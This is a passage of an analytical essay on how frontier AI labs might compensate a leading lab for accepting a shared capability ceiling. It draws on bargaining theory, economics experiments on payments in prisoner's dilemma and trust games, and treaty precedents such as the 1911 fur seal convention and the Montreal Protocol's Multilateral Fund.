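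A cannot solve the problem just by announcing its loss. Fearon shows that if a side gives up nothing by making an announcement, the other side learns nothing from it, because everyone would make whichever announcement brought the best terms. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had dismissed such warnings in advance as "blustering".

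Proving an advantage can also reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not show Russia its strength without revealing plans that its strength partly depended on. A lab whose lead consists of an unreleased model has the same problem because showing the model to rivals could destroy the lead. Outside evaluators could examine the model in confidence and report only how far ahead it is. That would limit exaggeration, but the evaluators would still have to estimate how much money the lead was worth.

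### Gains that stay where they are

Now suppose every lab does value the lower risk at 12, and everyone knows it. The surplus is 23, but the 18 that B and C pay A is still 3 more than the agreement earns them in cash. Their accounts will show that 3 as an expense with no matching income. A board that takes the danger seriously might approve the payment, but its lenders might object.

If the parties could transfer every gain, which bargaining theorists call transferable utility, only the total would matter, because payments could divide a surplus of 23 in any way the parties liked. Without transferable utility, a large surplus may not be enough. B cannot transfer its safety gain of 12, so the labs also need enough cash, or something else of value, to reach a division that everyone accepts.

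Most real cases lie between these extremes. B and C could borrow the money, sell shares or cut research, but then each dollar they pay would cost them more than a dollar. They will still pay if their safety gains cover the extra cost.

| Value of lower risk to each lab | Surplus | Amount A and D need | Amount B and C must find elsewhere | Most they would bear per dollar found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
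| 12 | 23 | 18 | 3 | $8.00 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | $4.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 26 | 11 | $1.27 |
| 6 | −1 | 28 | 13 | $0.92 |

D, the open-weight developer, needs a payment if it values the lower risk at less than 10. In the bottom row, B and C would not pay even if raising money cost them nothing. When the labs value safety at 12, a shortage of cash stops the deal only if raising money is extremely expensive or impossible, but at 7, ordinary difficulty in raising money could stop it.

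### Could the labs turn safety into cash?

B and C could close the gap of 3 if each could turn just 1.5 of its safety gain of 12 into money, through lower liability, cheaper insurance or more trust from customers. They could then pay A entirely out of what the agreement earned them.

There is little evidence that liability or insurance could put a price on the risk of a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, treats liability as one way to slow a race. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a disaster destroys the company, its owners lose everything whether or not they are liable, so liability adds nothing to their loss. Liability works better for accidents that the lab would survive. An insurer may also be unable to pay claims after a very large disaster, and it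 has no past disasters from which to calculate a premium.

Customers' trust in a lab also depends partly on how it compares with its competitors. A customer who chooses a lab because it is safer loses that reason once all the labs follow the same rules. To increase revenue across the labs, the agreement would have to lead customers to buy more from the industry as a whole. This could happen, but Anthropic has warned its investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue. A lower insurance quote for labs that joined would be better evidence of a financial benefit than a lab's claim that its customers care about safety.

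### Losses that money does not fully replace

A paused lab may lose the researchers who made it a leader. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post whose author claims no knowledge of how labs work internally, argues that a pause would hurt the people who train frontier models most, and that they have enough influence to lead a revolt. They could threaten to leave together for competitors, taking valuable knowledge with them. Under a common ceiling, A stops while B and C continue, so A's researchers could move to B or C. B and C could pay A 18 for its restraint and then hire some of the researchers who would have restored its lead.

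The post recommends warning researchers early about a pause, giving them other projects, and even offering several years of paid leave. Keeping 1,000 researchers on leave at $2 million a year each would cost A $2 billion a year, which is affordable next to a payment of 18. But pay would probably not satisfy everyone who wanted to keep building the most capable models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes frontier labs as attracting leading talent with "ever-growing pay packages", so rivals could also offer researchers more than their leave pay.

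Employees who own shares in the lab have another reason to oppose a pause. Commenters on the post suggest paying staff in money that keeps its value and buying back their shares. A buyback at the old price would move the loss from employees to the other shareholders, who might oppose the pause instead. It would not add to A's total loss of 30, which already includes the fall in the company's value.

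Control over how people use the technology is harder to price. A lab that wants to be first because it distrusts its rivals' judgment may not see their money as compensation. Fearon is sceptical of claims that parties cannot divide what they are fighting over. Princes used to buy and sell territory, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He suggests that politics, rather than the nature of the disputed good, is usually what prevents a division. B and C could offer A a veto over certain uses of their models, such as weapons. That would replace some of A's lost influence, but only if B and C honoured the veto after they caught up.

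### The timing problem

Under a common ceiling, lab A loses its lead within months, perhaps permanently. The other labs benefit later. If A isn't paid until then, it must ask labs that no longer fear its lead to pay for benefits they already have. Ukraine had a similar problem after it gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for security assurances.

Fearon's model of preventive war explains why this can stop a deal that both sides would prefer. Suppose a market is worth 1 a year forever, and the labs value each year at 90% of the one before, so the market is worth 10 in total. In a race today, the leader would have a 70% chance of winning the whole market and the follower a 30% chance. The race would cost each lab 2. The leader expects 5 from racing and the follower expects 1, so both would be better off with a permanent split that gave the leader 6 and the follower 4.

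But if the leader pauses and the follower catches up within a year, the follower's chance of winning a race rises to 60%. It can then threaten to race unless the leader accepts 20% of the market, which is all a race would be worth to the leader by then. Even if the leader kept the entire market for the first year, it would get only 2.8 from pausing. It can foresee this, so it races. In general, the leader refuses when

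δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the follower's chances of winning before and after it catches up, *c* is what a race costs the leader, and δ is the weight on next year relative to this one. The formula assumes that the follower's later demand leaves the leader something.

In this example, the follower breaks its promise because its new position makes doing so profitable, not because either lab misunderstands the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and treats such commitment problems as a greater danger than private information.

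Courts could help if both labs were within their reach, but a lab would have reason to fight its promise if the prize were very large. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that a company that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its pledge for that year alone. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, part of a study of the pledge in several legal systems, argues that the law lacks satisfactory remedies if a developer breaks the pledge. For example, if a court set damages at what the pledge had seemed worth when the company signed it, the company could pay them and keep most of the windfall.

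### Paying for a disaster that does not happen

A contract that pays A for preventing a disaster would be hard to enforce, because if no disaster happens, nobody can observe whether A's restraint prevented one. Suppose a sceptic thinks it equally likely that the agreement cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10% or that it leaves the risk at 20%. If the dangerous period ends safely, the sceptic should raise the probability that the agreement worked from 50% to only about 53%, and a court would have no better basis for deciding whether A had earned the payment.

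Paying A after a disaster is no more promising. In Gan's model, a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of every lab, so nobody would be left to pay A, and A might not survive to receive the money.

B and C could instead promise to pay A if the period ended safely. With a 10% risk of disaster, a promise of 20 is worth 18 to A. B and C would owe the money only if they survived, but they would owe it even if A had raced in secret and been lucky. So the payment would also have to depend on A's conduct, such as how much computing power it used for training and when it released its models. Evaluators can check both, at least if A gives them access.

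### Comparing forms of payment

The six forms below address different obstacles.

| Form of payment | Does it help with a shortage of cash? | Does it protect A if B and C pull ahead? | Does it help when labs disagree about risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments | A little | Partly | No |
| Escrow | No, it needs more cash early | Yes | No |
| Shares in B and C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment on a measurable event | Not if the event occurs | Only with escrow | Yes |
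| Shared computing power | Partly | Partly | No |
| Public payer | Yes | If the government keeps its word | Partly |

Suppose the ceiling lasts 18 months and B and C pay A an instalment of 3 at the start of each quarter. If they miss a payment, A can resume development. That threat is strong at first, but if B and C have caught up after a year, it does little to secure the last two payments. The labs should therefore make the early instalments larger, although B and C then lose more if A takes the money and resumes anyway.

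A bank could hold the full 18 in escrow and release 3 to A at the end of each quarter, once evaluators confirm that A has stayed under the ceiling. B and C could not then refuse to pay after pulling ahead. But escrow would worsen their cash problem, because they would need all 18 at signing, while their business gains of 15 arrive later. If capital costs them 10% a year, tying up the money would cost them about 1.6 more.

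A could be paid in shares of its rivals instead of cash. If B and C are worth 120 each, 7.5% of both companies would replace a cash payment of 18. B and C would not have to raise money, and A's shares would rise in value if they pulled ahead. If B and C also held shares in A, all three would have less reason to race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, dividing the prize equally removes the pressure to deploy too early.

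Gan does not model cross-ownership, but the formulas extend to it. If each of the three labs owned 20% of each rival, the reduction in cumulative hazard needed to persuade a lab to accept another month of delay would fall from 8.3% to about 3.5%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to between 33% and 49%. These results depend on Gan's assumed risk, and competition authorities might well object to such large holdings. Shares without control also would not reassure a lab that distrusted its rivals' judgment.

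**Payment on a measurable event.** Labs can use their disagreement about the risk to make a deal. Suppose B and C together promise A 20 if two years pass without any AI system causing more than $1 billion of damage. A puts the chance of this at 95%, while B and C put it at 75%. A therefore values the promise at 19, more than the 18 it needs, while B and C expect to pay 15, exactly what their businesses gain.

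Yildiz describes a comparable arrangement in lawsuits, where the parties still go to trial but agree in advance on a high payment for one verdict and a low payment for the other. In the labs' version, A would have an incentive to hide an accident, and B and C would profit from one. An independent body would have to decide whether an accident had occurred.

B and C could compensate A with computing power, which they may have to spare when they are short of cash and can withdraw if A breaks the agreement. But A could also use it to race. Fearon describes a similar danger in territorial concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. B and C should therefore restrict the chips to serving customers or to safety research, and check how A uses them.

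Kapelko relies on exclusion from future deals to keep labs honest. This may work while labs expect to need one another, but not against a lab about to win the race. Fearon makes this point with an example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain either of them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

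When every lab values the lower risk at 12, a government could close the cash gap by paying 3. At a value of 6, it would need to pay only 1 if B and C contributed everything they were willing to, but 13 if they contributed only their business gains. Labs that expected a government to fill any gap would naturally overstate it. Fixing the subsidy in advance would limit such overstatement. In the example with values from 0 to 60, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives 10 as the smallest outside subsidy that would let the parties make every worthwhile deal.

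The government would also be paying for a speculative gain, but even a very small gain could justify the payment. If a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion, a $13 billion payment is worthwhile if the agreement lowers the probability of that disaster by at least 0.13 percentage points. The labs needed a reduction of 5.2 percentage points because they counted only their own losses.

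## Laboratory experiments on payments and uncertain gains

The calculations so far assume that a lab accepts any payment that covers its loss. If joining would cost A $18 billion, it would refuse $17 billion and accept $19 billion. People are less predictable. Economists have studied how they respond to such offers in experiments, mostly with students playing for a few dollars.

### Payments before a prisoner's dilemma

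In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) let each player offer to pay the other for cooperating before they chose whether to cooperate. The offers were binding, so players had to pay a partner who cooperated even if they themselves had defected.

The table gives the payoffs to players 1 and 2, first without payments and then with offers of 5 from player 1 and 4 from player 2.

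| Outcome | No payments | Offers of 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 11 | 4, 7 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Neither cooperates | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

Without payments, player 1 always gains 3 by defecting and player 2 always gains 4. Offers of 3 to player 1 and 4 to player 2 would cancel those gains, and one unit more for each would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. In theory, then, everybody should make sufficient offers and cooperate. In the experiment, the cooperation rate rose from 26% to about 50%.

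Player 1 pays 5 and receives 4, so the net transfer is only 1. The offers work because a player that defects loses its reward, much as it would lose a deposit. Two labs could do the same by each putting money in escrow, to be paid to the other lab if that lab slows down. They would have to tie up large sums, but if both slowed down, each would get most of its money back from the other.

This addresses cheating, but A would lose under the common ceiling even if every lab obeyed it, so A needs a net payment.

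In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) tested the same mechanism on three other games. They recruited 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, most of them graduate students or undergraduates with very good grades. For each game, 32 students could make offers and 16 could not. The students played 25 rounds, changing partners at random.

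| Payoffs in cents (players 1, 2) | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| Neither cooperates | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 52, 60 | 40, 60 | 52, 44 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 8, 8 | 4, 8 | 8, 0 |
| Cooperation without offers | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with offers | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

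Cooperation roughly quadrupled in the last two games and more than tripled in the first. This is especially impressive because these games are harder to solve than Andreoni and Varian's. Suppose that in Game 1 player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16. If both cooperate, they get 44 and 48, and neither would gain by defecting. But if player 2 defects, player 1 gets 24 by cooperating and 28 by defecting. So even with these offers, each player should cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same.

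Smaller offers are enough in such games. In Andreoni and Varian's game, offers that made cooperation strictly better had to total 9, more than the 7 the two players would earn without cooperating. In Game 1, a total of 22 was enough, less than half of the 52 the players would earn without cooperating. Labs that already expect one another to slow down could likewise use smaller deposits than labs that expect the others not to.

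Cooperation was least common in Game 3, where mutual cooperation raised the players' combined payoff by a third, compared with 77% in Game 1 and 91% in Game 2. Charness and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because the theory also predicts cooperation less firmly for Game 3. But if people do cooperate less when the gain is small, a pacing agreement with a surplus barely above zero could fail even when the payments are sufficient in theory.

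A student who made the wrong choice in these games lost a few cents, and average earnings were about $15 for an hour, including $5 for turning up. Companies with billions at stake would study the offers more carefully, which might bring their choices closer to what the theory predicts. They would also have far more reason to try to avoid paying, which the students could not do because the experimenters collected every payment. The two experiments are good evidence that enforceable payments change behaviour, but they do not show whether labs could make their payments enforceable.

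### Paying more than the loss

Cooperation depended heavily on the size of the offers. In Game 1, player 1 gains 12 by defecting against a partner that cooperates, so it needs an offer of at least 12 to offset that gain. Player 2 needs at least 8. Charness and colleagues found the least cooperation when one or both offers were too small. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when both offers were sufficient but at least one only equaled the gain from defecting. It rose by another 18 to 38 points when both offers exceeded that gain.

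A player who receives exactly 12 earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. If its partner stands to gain 32 from its cooperation but offers only the minimum of 12, the player may defect to punish the partner's stinginess, since doing so costs it nothing. A very small extra payment can be enough to prevent this. In Game 2, where the minimum was 8 cents for each player, 27 pairs offered each other 9 cents, and both players cooperated in 23 of those pairs.

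Those offers were also attractive because they were equal. In Game 1, when the offers were large enough in theory to support cooperation, both players cooperated 77% of the time if the offers were equal, 52% if they brought the final payoffs closer together, and 40% if they pushed the payoffs further apart. The equal and diverging groups had only about 20 pairs each, but cooperation was lowest with diverging offers in all three games.

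Equal payments between labs cancel out, so they can't satisfy a lab that needs compensation. At best, the labs can make a payment that narrows the difference between them. In the four-lab example, paying A does this, because A is the only lab that would otherwise lose. But the staff of B and C may compare the companies' total wealth instead, and see the payment as a gift to the richest lab. Charness and colleagues' results suggest that an appeal to fairness would not change their minds. Players cooperated more when offers narrowed the gap by benefiting them, but not when narrowing it cost them money.

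*Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010) comes closer to A's situation, because only one side pays and the other would lose without a payment. An investor starts with 2 and can keep it or invest it. If she invests, the money grows to 8, and a second player, the allocator, decides whether to split it equally or keep it all. A selfish allocator keeps it all, so a cautious investor doesn't invest, although both would be better off if she invested and he shared. The investor is like A, and the allocator is like B and C, which would gain from A's restraint.

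Bracht had 240 participants play this game for five rounds. They then played ten more in which the allocator could first promise a binding payment for investing, except in a control group. A payment of 2 would equal what the investor gave up. Bracht varied the largest payment allowed.

| Largest payment allowed | Investors who invested, rounds 1–5 | Investors who invested, rounds 6–15 | Allocators who then split the money, rounds 6–15 |
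|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 13% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% | 13% |

Only the group with a limit of 3 invested significantly more than the control group. Bracht's conclusion that the success of break-even offers is uncertain seems fair, but he had only three or four sessions for each condition and treated each session as one observation, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The groups also differed before any payments were possible. Investment rose by 6 points in the group with a limit of 2 and fell by 17 in the control group, so break-even offers may have had a larger effect than the final rates show. A limit of 1 seems to have had no effect, since investment in that group fell as much as in the control group.

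Even with the highest limit, nearly a third of investors refused. The average payment was only about 2, so some of them had received poor offers. Investment in this group reached about 80% in the last rounds, so practice may have helped, but labs negotiating a pacing agreement would not get 15 attempts.

The last column of the table shows that 41% of allocators shared voluntarily when they could not pay, but only 13% did when they could offer at least the break-even amount. They seem to have felt that the payment settled their obligation. A lab that had paid a rival to slow down might similarly feel less obliged to share safety research with it, so the labs should write any expectation of sharing into the contract.

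If every lab values the lower risk of disaster at 12, the others can pay A more than twice what it needs to make up its loss. If each values it at 7, A and D together need 26, and B and C can pay at most 29. That allows a margin of about 12%, which is similar to the extra cent in Game 2 but well below the 50% by which Bracht's largest payment exceeded the investor's loss.

### More choices and more players

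In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can only cooperate or defect, whereas a lab can slow down by any amount. *Choice overload, coordination and inequality* (Midler, Figuières and Willinger, 2013) investigated why the payment mechanism worked better in some experiments than in others. In its game, one party's activity harmed another, and the injured party could pay for a reduction. The mechanism became less efficient as the number of possible actions grew. Unequal outcomes were also a key factor, but adding equilibria did not reduce efficiency. An agreement that offers labs two or three standard levels of restraint, each with a published payment, may therefore work better than one that lets them negotiate every detail.

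Larger groups have the free-rider problem as well. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) let players form coalitions to provide something that benefited members and outsiders alike. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition, few players joined, as the theory of stable coalitions predicts. Less demanding coalitions did not attract more members, although the same theory predicts that they would. Groups did much better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal was binding on all members.

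Members could not pay one another in that experiment, so it does not test compensation. But it casts some doubt on the idea that labs could persuade a reluctant leading lab to join just by proposing a looser limit. How labs agree on the limit may matter as much as how strict it is. Binding every lab to the lowest proposal would give each a say, though a lab that saw no danger could propose almost no restriction.

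The experimenters' role as enforcer also matters here. In another coalition experiment, members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Many broke them, and the groups provided less than when compliance was guaranteed at no cost. Provision increased when the coalition could form only if everyone joined, which gives some support for a minimum-participation clause.

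### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

The players in all these games knew what cooperation would achieve, but labs considering a pacing agreement do not know how much they must slow down to prevent a disaster, or how bad the disaster would be.

In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg let students in groups of ten contribute money to avert a catastrophe that would cost every member of the group. When the students knew how much the group had to raise, they usually raised it. They still cooperated when the size of the loss was uncertain. But when they knew only a range for the required total, contributions collapsed and the catastrophe became almost certain.

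A simplified example shows why. Ten players will each lose $20 unless the group contributes enough, and each can contribute up to $10. If they know that the group needs exactly $50, each can give $5. A player who then gives only $4 saves $1 but loses $20, so nobody holds back. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents to the player who gives it and $2 to the group. A selfish player therefore keeps the dollar, although the group would do best if everybody gave the full $10.

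Every contribution is therefore decisive when the threshold is known, but uncertainty about it brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves partly because they know exactly where the safety threshold is. If real labs cannot locate it, each will be tempted to go slightly faster, since doing so adds only a little danger. Research that shows which capabilities are dangerous might then do more for cooperation than a better estimate of the damage.

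Payments could help in principle. When one player in the example contributes another dollar, the other nine gain a total of $1.80, and a payment of 80 cents would be enough to make that player willing to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could not make such payments, so the experiment identified the problem but did not test this solution.

Their students knew the range of possible thresholds and what each contribution cost. Similarly, a player in Game 1 could see from the payoff table that their partner needed at least 12 cents, but labs have no such table showing A's loss. In a doctoral thesis on bargaining over shared projects that need a minimum total contribution, Zhang notes that incomplete information often makes the bargaining fail. B and C might offer A what they believe is well above its loss and still offer too little. The success rates in Charness and colleagues' games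 are therefore probably better than labs could expect from the same mechanism.

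## Treaties that paid reluctant parties

Governments have tried paying one another to accept treaties on fur seals, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They must estimate the losses themselves, and no one can force them to pay, whereas the experimenters in the laboratory set each player's loss and enforced every payment.

### The fur seal convention of 1911

Northern fur seals live mostly at sea and come ashore to breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. In 1911 the largest herd bred on American islands, with smaller herds on Russian and Japanese islands. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the seals at sea. This was wasteful because hunters could not tell males from females in the water, so they killed many mothers, and many of the seals they shot sank. On land, hunters could select young males, which the herd could spare because one adult male mates with many females.

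A ban on hunting at sea would therefore yield more skins in the long run. But Canada had no breeding islands, so it would lose its catch and gain nothing. The United States, Russia and Japan had already agreed on protection in 1897, but their *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* could take effect only if Great Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, also joined. Britain disapproved, and the agreement lapsed.

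The *Convention for the Preservation and Protection of Fur Seals* (1911) banned hunting seals at sea and gave parties a share of the skins taken on land.

| Owner of the islands | Owner keeps | Canada gets | Japan gets | United States gets | Russia gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 15% | 15% | – | 0% |
| Russia | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0% | – |
| Japan | 70% | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |

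If a herd ever settled on British territory, Britain would give 10% of the skins to each of the other three.

The treaty did not require anyone to measure what the sealers lost. A share as small as 15% could be enough because the recipient had no hunting costs. Suppose a country's fleet took 10,000 skins a year at sea, and ships and crews used up 80% of their value. The fleet's profit would be worth 2,000 skins, and 15% of a land harvest of about 13,300 would replace it. (These figures are hypothetical.)

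The sealers would lose their income at once, while the herd would need years to recover. The United States therefore advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect and recovered the money later by keeping part of their share of the skins. It had already promised Britain the same advance in a bilateral treaty that February, according to the text published by the FCDO (1911), the British foreign ministry. The parties valued the skins at the London market price less transport costs, and an umpire would settle any dispute.

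The treaty also protected the recipients against a poor harvest. Britain and Japan would each get at least 1,000 American skins in any year with a commercial harvest. If the United States took 20,000 skins, each would receive 3,000, but if it took only 5,000, each would receive 1,000 instead of 750. If the United States stopped the harvest, it owed each $10,000 a year, which it could later recover in skins with 4% interest. The United States could suspend both the harvest and the payments if the herd fell below 100,000.

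An owner could still have cheated by handing over its worst skins, so the shares applied to the value of the skins as well as their number. To keep owners from harvesting very few seals, the treaty allowed Russia and Japan to stop their harvests completely only in the first five years. In the following ten, they had to take at least 5% of their seals each year, unless that would have required taking more than 85% of the three-year-old males.

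The treaty banned hunting seals at sea, with an exception only for indigenous hunters who used canoes and no firearms. To enforce the ban, members could seize each other's sealing ships outside territorial waters, but the ship's own country would try the crew. Members also closed their ports to sealers and banned imports of skins without an official mark. Outsiders could still hunt, but they could no longer sell their catch in London, the market the treaty used to set its prices.

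The United States stopped commercial killing on its islands for five years from 1912, and the herd there grew from somewhat over 100,000 seals to well over a million by the time the treaty ended. The pause on land helped the herd recover, but it would have achieved much less if ships had gone on killing breeding females at sea.

After the first 15 years, any member could leave with 12 months' notice. Japan gave notice on 23 October 1940, according to the UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia*, and the treaty ended a year later. Japan complained that the seals were eating fish that its boats could have caught. If so, the treaty's success had caused a loss that Japan's share of the skins was not meant to cover. Relations between Japan and the United States were also close to collapse, so the complaint may not have been Japan's main reason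 for leaving. After the war, a later agreement in the Marine Mammal Commission's collection again divided the skins among the governments.

The gain from the ban was easy to divide because it consisted of skins, which governments could count, value at a market price and ship. The payment also grew with the herd, which gave the sealing countries a reason to want the ban to succeed. A lab that receives stock in its rivals has a similar incentive, but only to the extent that the agreement raises their profits.

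### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries used small amounts of these chemicals but expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators. The substitutes cost more, and companies in rich countries held many of the patents. China and India did not join at first. If they had expanded production as planned, they could have offset much of the members' reductions.

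The members responded in 1990 by agreeing to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing ones to comply. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to meet the early deadlines, much like the phased rules for countries joining the European Union. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Negotiators had China and India in mind, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

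The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment and will save $300,000 in running costs. Its incremental cost is $900,000. The Fund also applies cost-effectiveness thresholds, which limit what it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated. If the factory uses 80,000 kilograms a year and the threshold is $10, it can receive at most $800,000 and must cover the other $100,000 itself.

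Countries have less room to bluff under this formula than when they are asked what they would accept, because an engineer can check the price of equipment. The formula is harder to apply when a company has to shut down instead of converting. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production in stages. It paid in instalments as inspectors confirmed the cuts, so neither country could take all the money and keep producing.

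According to UNEP, the United Nations body that hosts the Protocol's secretariat, companies that switched early to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) at their own expense can still get money from the Fund to replace them. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the members agreed to reduce them too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. If the Fund had excluded these companies, others would have learned to wait for a payment before acting. A lab that had already slowed down at its own expense could ask for the same treatment.

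### Whether the donors kept paying

Donors renew the Multilateral Fund every three years. The Fund lists budgets of between $450 million and $573 million for every period from 1994 to 2023, and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The budgets add up to $6.2 billion, but this is more than the donors paid, because money left over from one period counts again in the next. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, almost $429 million of the $965 million was to come from the previous period. New contributions for the three years were about $526 million.

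The next budget was harder to agree on. In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The total is little more than half of the lowest estimate by the treaty's expert panel, which put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The large carry-over suggests that the budget was small partly because recipients were slow to spend what they already had, and not only because donors were reluctant.

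A developing country that joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 could not have known how much money it would receive in 2027. But it could slow its phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the payments stopped, at least until it had converted its factories. A lab that stopped training for a year would have similar leverage over its funders during that year, but only if it could resume without having fallen too far behind.

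### Money or trade restrictions?

The Protocol also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and restricts trade in some products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore became more expensive as more countries joined.

By one measure the treaty is a great success, since its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) attributes this "in large part" to the Fund. IGSD, an environmental institute, published the report just before donors were due to decide on the Fund's next budget, so it had a reason to stress what the money had done. The economist Scott Barrett has put much of the emphasis on the trade restrictions, because they removed the advantage of free-riding.

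The cases of South Korea and Taiwan support Barrett's view. South Korea qualified as a developing country but joined without asking the Fund for money. Taiwan could not join because of its disputed status, but it cut its use of the chemicals to avoid the restrictions. Both depended heavily on manufactured exports and were rich enough to pay for the change.

China and India had much larger home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, so a trade ban threatened them less. They were also the two countries the others most wanted to bring in. Both had demanded money and joined soon after the other countries offered it, so the payments probably influenced their decisions. Money alone might not have been enough, because both countries also knew that the trade restrictions were coming.

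The trade restrictions reduced the payment a country needed to join, as penalties on outsiders do in the treaty models. Under its formula, the Fund pays the agreed cost regardless of what a country would lose by staying out. Donors may therefore have paid some countries more than necessary, but they avoided bargaining with each country over how badly it wanted to trade.

The industrial countries could afford to pay because they gained so much from protecting the ozone layer. A thinner layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer, and the US government estimated in the 1980s that the benefits of protection to Americans would far exceed the costs. Avoiding cancers did not give the donors money to pass on, so they paid from taxes, and the sums were small for governments of their size. Labs B and C in the four-lab example cannot raise taxes, so it is much harder for them to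 turn the same kind of gain into payments.

### HFC-23 and the reward for pollution

Payments can also encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, traps over 14,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. Burning the gas costs very little relative to the warming it prevents.

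Most of the money for this in the 2000s came through the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, rather than the Multilateral Fund. Companies in rich countries could meet their emission targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant could therefore earn 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant. At $10 a credit, this came to $3,510, more than the refrigerant usually sold for.

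Plants were now making the refrigerant, HCFC-22, mainly to earn credits for destroying its waste gas, HFC-23. The rules covered only existing plants and limited how much waste gas each could claim for, but plants still had an incentive to produce up to their limits and no incentive to reduce their waste. Some generated more HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant when they could claim credits than when they could not. Because HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, the climate payments also worked against the Montreal Protocol. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

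The Multilateral Fund now pays for some HFC-23 destruction. It covers the cost of destroying the gas, not the market price of the avoided emissions, so a plant has little to gain from producing extra waste. But at their November 2026 meeting, the Protocol's members were still discussing a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and what scientists observe in the atmosphere, and they asked for further analysis.

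The mistake was to pay recipients far more than it cost them to avoid each unit of pollution, while letting them decide how much pollution there would be to avoid. Paying AI labs for every large training run they cancelled would repeat it, because a lab could plan runs it never intended to carry out. The Multilateral Fund guards against this by refusing to pay for converting CFC-using factories built after July 1995. Founders of a pacing agreement could base payments on the computing power a lab had before anyone proposed the payments.

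### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Russia and the United States both wanted them moved to Russia. In *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, lists what Ukraine wanted to know before it agreed. It wanted to know who would protect it once the weapons were gone, who would pay for the valuable uranium in the warheads, who would cover the cost of destroying the missiles, silos and bombers, and under what conditions they would be destroyed.

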